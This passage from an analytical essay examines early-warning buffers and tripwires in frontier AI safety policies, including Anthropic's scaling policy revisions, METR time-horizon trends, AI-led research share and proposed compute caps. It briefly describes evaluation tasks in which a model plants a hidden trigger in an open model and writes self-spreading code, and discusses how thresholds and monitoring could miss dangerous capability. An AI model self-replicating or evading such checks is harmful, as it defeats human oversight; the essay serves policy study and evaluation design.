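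Stopping before a model became dangerous was difficult because thorough tests are slow and a model may keep improving between them. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during a training run, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to give early warning and "aimed to set the size of our safety buffer to 6x". Because this buffer was larger than the fourfold gap between tests, a model that passed the warning level unnoticed should still have been below the dangerous level at the next test.

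It might not have been short by much. Suppose a model just misses the warning level at one test, and the next test comes after a fourfold rise. The distance left is then:

log₂(6/4) ≈ 0.58 doublings

So the buffer guaranteed a little over half a doubling after detection. Anthropic could accept such a small margin because its planned response was to stop training, which it could do at once. Its buffer only had to cover the gap between tests and the time needed to run them, whereas Elvis and Milligan's three doublings have to cover the decades a whole economy might take to slow down.

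Even that could be tight, because compute within a single training run grows roughly linearly, whatever the industry's doubling time. A 100-day run that ends at ten times the effective compute of a model that just missed the warning would reach 4× on day 40 and 6× on day 60. Anthropic intended to let training continue during the tests, so it would have had 20 days to finish them and decide.

### The buffers in months

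OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for testing at shorter intervals, whenever effective compute had more than doubled or OpenAI's researchers had made a major algorithmic breakthrough. It didn't specify a buffer, but its restrictions applied to models that OpenAI expected to reach a given risk level as well as to those that had reached it. In one worked example, staff predict that a model will reach "critical" cybersecurity risk within six months, and OpenAI stops developing it until safeguards are ready.

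Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had the widest testing interval of the three. The company aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Compute growth could therefore use up a 6× buffer before the next test.

How long any of these factors lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows:

| Rise in effective compute | Doublings | At 9× a year | At 15× a year | At 50× a year |
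|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (OpenAI's interval) | 1 | 3.8 months | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 4× (Anthropic's interval) | 2 | 7.6 months | 6.1 months | 4.3 months |
| 6× (Anthropic's buffer, Google DeepMind's interval) | 2.6 | 9.8 months | 7.9 months | 5.5 months |
| 8× (the one-eighth principle) | 3 | 11.4 months | 9.2 months | 6.4 months |

The middle rate assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold. The lowest rate assumes threefold for both, an example that Anthropic uses in its current policy to explain a different threshold. The highest rate uses Epoch AI's best guess that algorithms improve tenfold a year.

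At 15× a year, effective compute doubles roughly every three months. If growth were smooth, the three-month rule would prompt a test well before the 4× rule did. A model could then be at most about 2× past the warning when Anthropic noticed, leaving almost five months before the danger level. The 4× rule mattered mainly for large jumps from one training run to the next.

### What Anthropic found after a year

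In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own rules and reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). At 15× a year, effective compute grows by about 2% in three days, so the delay itself hardly mattered. Anthropic said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the interval between tests to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush.

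Two other findings were more serious. In one domain, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the 6× buffer. It said its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Some tests had also left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

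The new version of the policy kept the 4× interval but dropped the 6× buffer, which had lasted 13 months. Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

The longer interval would have weakened the buffer anyway. If effective compute grows smoothly at 15× a year, it grows 3.9× in six months, so the shortest time between detection and danger would have fallen from almost five months to about two.

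Anthropic also decided that the self-copying abilities it had first chosen as a threshold did not call for level 3 safeguards, and made them a checkpoint for further testing instead. That may well have been right, but it meant that the original warning had been set a fixed distance below a threshold that Anthropic no longer considered dangerous.

### Why the distance is hard to measure

A mining company can survey an asteroid to estimate how much iron it contains and correct the estimate as it digs, but a model test produces a score, and someone then has to work out how far that score is from one that would indicate danger.

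Anthropic's 2023 test for self-copying was indirect. It used five sample tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours, including adding a hidden trigger to an open model and writing a program that spread across poorly protected machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the warning level if it passed at least half the tasks.

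Anthropic described 50% as a conservative pass mark, chosen to provide the buffer. To show that this mark corresponded to a 6× buffer, the company would have needed to know how success on the tasks rose with effective compute, and at what point on that curve a model became dangerous. It could not locate that point because nobody had yet built a model that dangerous.

Tests can also underestimate the model. If the true level of effective compute is u times what the tests suggest, and a model has grown by a factor j since it just missed the warning, then:

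doublings left = log₂ 6 − log₂ j − log₂ u

With j at 4, the buffer is gone once u reaches 1.5, so weak prompting could use up the remaining margin by hiding an improvement worth 50% more effective compute. In 2023, Anthropic tried to allow for this by counting a model as level 3 if it could reach the dangerous abilities with extra training costing less than 1% of the original. But a small amount of additional training can sometimes produce large gains, as OpenAI's o1 later showed.

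Effective compute was an uncertain measure. Anthropic proposed to track it with metrics such as how well a model predicts text, which miss gains from reinforcement learning. Regular testing partly made up for this, but it couldn't show how close a model was to being dangerous.

The buffer also relied on abilities improving smoothly. In its 2024 review, Anthropic gave smooth improvement as a reason rough estimates were good enough for the time being. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". A buffer measured in doublings gives little protection against an ability that appears within a single doubling.

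Anthropic had met this uncertainty in practice by February 2026, when it explained the third version of its policy and described a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. At a growth rate of 15× a year, a 6× buffer would be used up before an eight-month study ended.

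When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. This is a sensible response to a trigger set in the wrong place if the safeguards exist and the company can afford them, but taking precautions is much harder when the required response is to stop.

### Dropping the commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) included a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, no longer included it. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and some of its earlier commitments have become industry recommendations.

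The main reason Anthropic gives is competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also says that governments have acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that a company acting alone may be unable to achieve the safeguards required at the higher levels, citing a RAND report that calls security against the most capable attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

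In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund discuss another reason, which applies to any tripwire that a company assesses itself. If crossing a threshold means a costly pause, the company has an incentive to decide that it hasn't crossed it. Ambiguous tests make that easier by leaving plenty of room to interpret a borderline result, whereas a registry that was running out of IPv4 addresses couldn't persuade itself that it had more.

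Williams and Freund accept that the competition problem is real, but worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger because it required a sacrifice, and it might have pushed governments or other companies to act. If Anthropic instead reports that a risk is unacceptable and defends releasing the model anyway, that would have much less effect. They also fear that other companies, many of which based their policies on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

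They also argue that if competition is the obstacle, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill, and its chief executive has proposed legislation to slow frontier development. These moves answer part of the criticism. They also suggest that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, which would not depend on rivals.

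Despite these concerns, Williams and Freund became more positive about the rewrite as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment that the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new risk reports, which cover models used inside the company as well as those it sells. But outside review is required only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

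### Can a company bind itself?

Anthropic's commitment to pause always had exceptions. In 2023, the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state being close to causing a global catastrophe. The 2024 version of the policy had a much broader exception, which could apply if a rival was about to reach one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

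Anthropic had also said from the start that it would revise the policy. The board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the board's members, and the company has to publish them by the day they take effect. These steps prevent an executive from quietly dropping a rule just before a release, but the company can still change its rules, and it has issued nine versions of the policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026.

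A revisable commitment can still affect what a company does. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 and says the burden was reasonable. But it removed the commitment to pause before reaching the higher levels, where keeping it might have been a much heavier burden. Gerich's reserve of IPv4 addresses likewise lasted only until keeping it became burdensome.

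Anthropic's policy gave staff a deadline for building achievable safeguards, but this doesn't show that the company would have stopped training if stopping meant falling behind rivals. To ensure that it would stop, someone other than Anthropic would need the power to enforce the rule.

### What the policies keep

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy. That version no longer includes the 4× interval or any numerical buffer. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for models that are significantly more capable or risky than those it has already assessed. If effective compute grows 15× a year, it increases two- to fourfold between reports.

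The policy still commits Anthropic to delaying development in some cases, but these depend on its rivals. Once Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to develop one, it will delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay a highly capable model if every competitor with a similar one has strong safeguards and Anthropic has yet to match them. In other situations it would "strongly consider" a pause. "Highly capable" refers to Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in November that it had met this threshold on the basis of expected future models.

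OpenAI dropped its 2× rule in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Testing now depends mostly on what the company plans to release, with checks during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before, which weakens the case for timing tests by compute.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI still explicitly promises to halt further development if a model reaches the "critical" level in one of the areas it tracks, until it has specified adequate safeguards. It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

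Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision replaced the sixfold interval with a promise to test regularly. It kept an early alert, set so that the company would notice an approaching danger before the next round of tests.

Anthropic has also held back without a numerical trigger. In November 2026 it postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up. Amodei (2026) announced these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but in the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable".

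If the effective compute of Anthropic's rivals kept growing at 15× a year, it would rise by about 37%, a little under half a doubling, during the six-week delay.

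## Thresholds set on what AI can do

Anthropic measured its 6× buffer from dangerous abilities that it had described only briefly, which made it hard to say when a model had them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) tries to define such abilities well enough to test for them.

### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they aren't. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. It should be linked to a plausible way of causing roughly $10 billion in damage if the harm is fairly likely, or $100 billion if it is less likely. The protections should also be hard to build, because a company could adopt easy ones without waiting for a trigger. He proposes six tripwires, which cover weapons, hacking, persuasion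 and AI research.

The first tripwire concerns someone with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses it if it can advise this person as well as a human expert could, giving them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Few people have this expertise today, and very few of them want to use it this way, but the model would give everyone with access to it an expert adviser. Karnofsky cites the cost of COVID-19 as a reason to think the damage could run to trillions of dollars. The required protections are reliable safeguards against users who try to trick the model into helping, and security that stops thieves from copying it.

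Karnofsky suggests testing for the capability with a "limit eval", the hardest test that is practical to run. Novices would attempt laboratory tasks as difficult as the steps in making a weapon, but with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that can't spread between people. Some would have the model's help and a control group would not. Because this is slow and expensive, a company would start with cheaper tests that any dangerous model should pass, such as multiple-choice questions. A model that fails those is probably far from the tripwire. If a model does well even on the limit eval, no practical test could show that it is safe, and Karnofsky thinks the company should act as though the model may well be dangerous.

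Preparations start when Elvis and Milligan's tripwire is reached, but Karnofsky's requires them to be finished by then. A company using Karnofsky's therefore needs an earlier warning, and to time that warning it needs some idea of how fast its models are approaching the tripwire. The novices' success rate doesn't provide that, but three broader measures of AI have at least some record of growth.

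### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long skilled people need to do it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates success to task length, which can be written as:

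P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If β were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long, so a rule requiring 80% reliability would trigger two doublings of h later than one requiring 50%.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. At that rate, three doublings take about 11 months.

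Tasks have no maximum length, so somebody has to choose the limit. As an illustration only, suppose it were a work-month of 167 hours. One-eighth of that is 21 hours, which public models have already passed. At 27 hours, they are 2.6 doublings below the limit, or about nine and a half months at one doubling every 3.6 months. A limit of two work-months would add only one doubling.

The estimated doubling time depends on the period and the tasks used to measure it. The first three rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, and the last from the November report:

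| Trend | Doubling time | Three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 13 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 9 months |
| November 2026 estimate | about 110 days | 11 months |

On METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Changing the test therefore took two months off the leeway.

For a fixed set of tasks, the doubling time is fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis handles uncertainty in the time each task takes a person, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The time horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in those human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, so a trigger set at a particular number of hours could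 be more than four months early or late.

Long tasks make this worse. METR's January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on just five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, so the uncertainty about one model was larger than the whole leeway. In January, Cotra had given a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by March thought it much too low. The 27 hours that METR reported in November, on different tasks, is close to the original forecast.

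It also isn't clear that each doubling is an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship is close to what METR assumes, which gives some support to extrapolating from 27 hours.

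A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work, since they are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's rate, and Naam finds that the gap is widening. Some gap is not surprising, since METR itself reports that models do worse on messier tasks, but with a gap this large, a trigger set in hours would need to specify whether the hours are inferred from benchmarks or measured in companies' internal use.

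For its November report, METR also tested models' judgement by having them design new evaluations. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models were nonetheless "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from clearly below it a year earlier. We can't calculate a doubling time from grades like these.

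### A score that rises in a straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI describes the best score's recent rise of 14 points a year as linear. At that rate, a score of 150 would take nearly 11 years to double and another 21 to double again, so there is no fixed doubling time to put into the leeway formula.

Taking a fraction of the score makes no sense either, because its zero point is arbitrary. Suppose a score of 200 marked a dangerous model. One-eighth of that is 25, which is 12.5 years of progress below the limit. Adding 100 points to every score would change nothing about the models, but the limit would become 300, one-eighth of it would be 37.5, and the gap would grow to almost 19 years.

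A trigger for this index should be set a number of points below the limit. At the present rate, a response that takes 18 months needs a margin of 21 points. If progress were twice as fast, that margin would last only nine months. The margin can also be expressed in doublings of the time horizon. If the index gains 14 points while the horizon grows tenfold, each doubling corresponds to about 4.2 points, and three doublings to about 13.

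Using a capability index to measure the pace of AI progress assumes that a point always represents the same amount of progress. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has this property. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that going from 140 to 150 on a capability index is as big an improvement as going from 150 to 160. If Lewis is right, the index can rank models but can't show whether progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down. That matters for the companies' thresholds for AI research, which depend on measuring the pace.

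### The share of AI research that AI leads

A percentage avoids having to choose a maximum. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

Going from 1% to 26% in six months takes 4.7 doublings, or one every 1.3 months. At that rate, the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude passed one-eighth in early July, and three more doublings would have taken it to 100% in less than four months, by the end of October. On 12 November, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still treated full automation as a future event.

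A share usually grows more slowly as it approaches 100%, because the remaining work is harder to hand over. An S-shaped (logistic) curve allows for this by assuming that the odds grow exponentially:

odds = p / (1 − p)

Here p is the share. At 1% the odds are about 0.010, and at 26% they are 0.35, so they doubled every 1.2 months. One-eighth corresponds to odds of one to seven. Counting from the middle of August, the two methods give:

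| Share led by Claude | Simple doubling | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | Early July 2026 | Around 1 July 2026 |
| 50% | Late September 2026 | Early October 2026 |
| 90% | Late October 2026 | Late January 2027 |
| 99% | End of October 2026 | Around 1 June 2027 |
| 100% | End of October 2026 | Never |

The methods give similar dates for when Claude's share passed one-eighth but different dates for every level above 50%. On the S-shaped curve, the share takes seven months to go from one-eighth to 90% and another four to reach 99%. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is more cautious. Extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data, he projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

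The curves can't be very precise because they are based on only two points, and the first is only an upper bound. If Claude's share in February was really 0.1%, it doubled about every three weeks, and three doublings would take just over two months.

Another weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led. If the ratings were double Claude's true share, the correct figure for August was 13%, and the share had only just reached one-eighth. Overestimating by a constant factor would not affect the doubling time. A change in the rating model, or in what counts as leading a project, would be harder to spot because it could look like growth. Human researchers could check a sample of the ratings, although they might also disagree about who led joint work.

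The danger point is not necessarily 100% automation. Research could become very hard to control well before then if the people who remain mostly approve whatever Claude proposes. A company could also automate everything and still have to wait for chips to run its experiments.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

All these calculations assume a constant doubling time, but AI that speeds up AI research could shorten it. If the first doubling takes T and each later one takes a fraction r of the one before, three doublings take:

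T × (1 + r + r²)

With r equal to 1, this is the familiar 3T. Starting from METR's 3.6 months:

| r | Three doublings last |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 months |
| 0.9 | 9.8 months |
| 0.8 | 8.8 months |
| 0.5 | 6.3 months |

If r stayed at 0.8 indefinitely, the doubling times would add up to T/(1 − r), or 18 months, at which point the formula gives an infinite time horizon. Growth would have to stop following this pattern before then.

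METR's record suggests fairly mild acceleration so far. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Over the next 44 months, the horizon doubled nearly nine times to reach 27 hours. If the doubling time fell steadily from seven months to 3.6 over that period, r was about 0.93, and the next three doublings would take about ten months. This estimate is rough because the tasks changed along the way.

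Whether r stays below 1 depends on a feedback loop that Davidson breaks into stages. Better models do more research work, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better models. The first stage has turned out much stronger than Davidson expected. The second is less certain, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and extra AI labour may achieve little without it. Some new methods may also work only at larger scales, so progress might have to wait for larger training runs. Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is probably closer than it seemed, but that runaway acceleration afterwards is far from inevitable.

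### Thresholds for accelerated research

A model crosses Karnofsky's AI research tripwire if it can do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at similar cost, or if it leads to dramatically faster AI progress than in 2022–2024. He is concerned about scale because the top teams have at most a few hundred people each, and a model that could replace them might add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more.

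Anthropic uses a similar pair of tests. The first is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost. The second is whether the company observes or expects twice the previous rate of progress in AI capabilities, with automation plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration likely. The previous rate is the fastest the company saw over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

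Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute had been growing ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold a year. Its doubling time would fall from 3.8 months to 1.9, and three doublings would take less than six months.

Anthropic's planned response includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, regular checks for dangerous behaviour and published reports with outside review. Anthropic recommends more for the whole industry, including protection against theft by the most capable states.

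OpenAI's higher "critical" level for self-improvement requires either an AI research scientist better than any human, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

Testing whether progress has doubled requires access to a company's internal data. METR's staff had this access at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

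The public part of the case relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. A threshold of 2 falls inside most of these ranges, so the measurement can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Lewis's objection also applies, because "1.9 times as fast" assumes that points on the index are equal in size.

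The cause of the acceleration is similarly uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests, because Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically and companies have deliberately trained their models to do well.

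Outsiders would have had trouble seeing any of this. Mowshowitz notes that anyone with access to only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The case for sustained acceleration depends on models that Anthropic had not released.

### Do these thresholds trigger too late?

A company can measure its pace only over some period, and it may speed up further in the meantime. Suppose that research starts at its normal pace and that the pace then doubles every year. By the time each test is met, the pace would be:

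| Test | Pace when the test is met |
|---|---|
| One year's progress in 6 months | 2.4 times normal |
| Two years' progress in 12 months | 2.8 times normal |
| Three years' progress in 18 months | 3.2 times normal |
| At least five times the normal pace for 6 months | 7.1 times normal |

The second row shows Anthropic's test if the company waits for a full year of evidence, and the last row assumes that OpenAI's "several months" means six. In those six months alone, OpenAI would make as much progress as it would in about three years at the old rate.

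Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) tries to avoid this by setting the warning below the danger level. It treats a threefold acceleration in software progress as dangerous and recommends pausing at twofold unless strong protections are in place. Companies would measure their progress every two months. The standard test for a twofold acceleration is three years' progress in 18 months, but in the table the pace has already passed threefold by the time this test is met. Where AI is very likely the cause, Forethought would accept one year's progress in six months, which on the same assumptions leaves about four months before the pace reaches threefold.

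Forethought adds a test of the model itself to catch a sudden jump. A company might give the model ten AI research tasks and argue that if it can't do five of them on its own, it won't greatly speed up research. This test doesn't depend on a long record of progress, but the company has to choose the tasks so that any dangerous model would complete at least five. That will be hard to establish, because models perform so differently on benchmarks and on real work.

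The words "observe or expect" in Anthropic's policy allow the company to act on a forecast without waiting a year. Anthropic also suggests in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. But a forecast can easily be swayed by the self-interested judgement that Williams and Freund worry about.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, though Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. People could reach opposite conclusions from a figure so close to the threshold, as they could from results in the "zone of ambiguity" in Anthropic's biology tests.

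On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nearly four months had passed, long enough for the time horizon to double once at METR's rate. If the models had crossed a threshold set three doublings before the danger on 15 July, two doublings would have remained by 5 November.

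## Proposed caps on AI compute

Nobody can yet measure how close a model is to being dangerous, but governments could make compute finite by setting a legal limit on it. Whether a one-eighth trigger would work depends on what counts toward that limit.

The one-eighth principle would work best with a lifetime budget. Suppose that governments allowed 10²⁸ FLOP for all frontier training, ever, which is enough for twenty runs the size of Grok 4's. Each run would permanently reduce what was left, and a regulator could keep count as IANA did with IP addresses. The trigger would be at 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If cumulative use grew fivefold a year, the rest would last 15.5 months. But a company could use the remaining seven-eighths on one enormous run, and better methods would keep raising what each remaining FLOP could achieve, neither of which is a problem with iron ore.

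The main recent proposals limit the size of each training run, or the share of a company's compute that goes to research, rather than setting a budget like this.

### A ceiling on each training run

The strictest proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

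The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. For existing models, the ban would start at 10²³ FLOP of further training, since many are public and nobody can recall them.

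Like the thresholds in existing laws, all these limits apply to each run separately. One of the precedents in the draft, a 1974 treaty, similarly limited each American or Soviet underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons without limiting how many tests either side could hold.

A one-eighth trigger would be useless here because developers already use far more compute than the cap allows. An eighth of the 10²⁴ FLOP cap is 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP. Tracing fivefold annual growth back from GPT-4 suggests that the largest training run passed that level around the start of 2020. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had passed the full cap, and Grok 4 used 500 times as much compute as the cap allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and setting the cap too high could be disastrous.

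The 10²² level is an early trigger, set at a hundredth of the cap. But developers would have to apply before training, so inspectors could take as long as they wanted, regardless of the doubling time.

To prevent secret runs, the draft would move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running efficiently would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

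The coalition could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. If output were constant and chips lasted five years, world capacity would level off at five years' output, even though the limit would apply only to annual production.

### How better methods erode a fixed cap

Suppose that a dangerous model needs an amount of compute C today, and that better methods cut this by a factor a each year. After t years it needs C/aᵗ. If the cap is C/8, a dangerous model fits under it once aᵗ reaches 8, so the margin lasts:

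time in years = log 8 / log a

This assumes that the cap holds and the largest run stays at C/8. Without a cap, the largest run would keep growing as well. If it grew fivefold a year from the same starting point, the time would be log 8 / log 5a. The difference between the two is what the cap gains:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | No cap | Compute frozen at the cap | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
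| 3× | 9.2 months | 22.7 months | 13.5 months |
| 10× | 6.4 months | 10.8 months | 4.4 months |
| 60× | 4.4 months | 6.1 months | 1.7 months |

The gains could be larger in practice, because freezing compute would also limit the experiments that produce better methods. A cap on single runs would limit those experiments less than a cap on all research compute, because a developer could still run many small ones.

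Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention like it would use up 2.85 of the three doublings in an eightfold margin at once.

A bigger margin only delays the problem. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls 3× a year, a cap meant to last twenty years would have to be about 3.5 billion times lower than what such a model needs today. A fixed cap alone therefore can't sustain a halt for decades, so the draft also bans research into much more efficient training methods and AI chips. The draft describes restricting research as undesirable but unavoidable, and as feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them and governments could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers.

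The draft also lets its technical director lower the caps immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. In that time, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall by about 9% at the slowest rate in the table and 29% at the fastest. A long disagreement between the two governments would do much more damage than the month's delay.

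### When lowering the cap stops working

If regulators keep lowering the cap, it eventually reaches the threshold above which training runs require permission. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would reach a threshold of 10²² FLOP in 4.2 years if it had to fall by a factor of 3 each year, and in 13 or 14 months if it had to fall by a factor of 60 each year. Every run large enough to require permission would then be illegal.

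The size of cluster that escapes monitoring would have to fall too. Starting from 16 H100s, it would reach a single chip in two and a half years at 3× a year, or eight months at 60×. *The Closing Window* argues that compute-based control would probably become infeasible if progress continued unabated, for example once someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on one consumer graphics chip. (Peter Barnett, who wrote it, is also a co-author of the draft treaty, so it isn't independent support.)

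Barnett classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because a government can confiscate chips but can't make researchers forget a better method. Training a dangerous model would also be close to irreversible. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and its developer can't prove to a foreign government that it has deleted every copy. A regulator who discovered that the cap had been too high would have to monitor not only training but also the use of AI, which can run on much smaller clusters.

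Barnett thinks nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, which is a serious problem for any early trigger. The one-eighth principle, for example, requires a rough estimate of the whole. Barnett recommends that governments act now to preserve their ability to restrain AI development, by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and developing ways to monitor how developers use chips. These measures cost much less than a halt, and a government could adopt them without deciding how near the danger is.

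### A limit on the share spent on research

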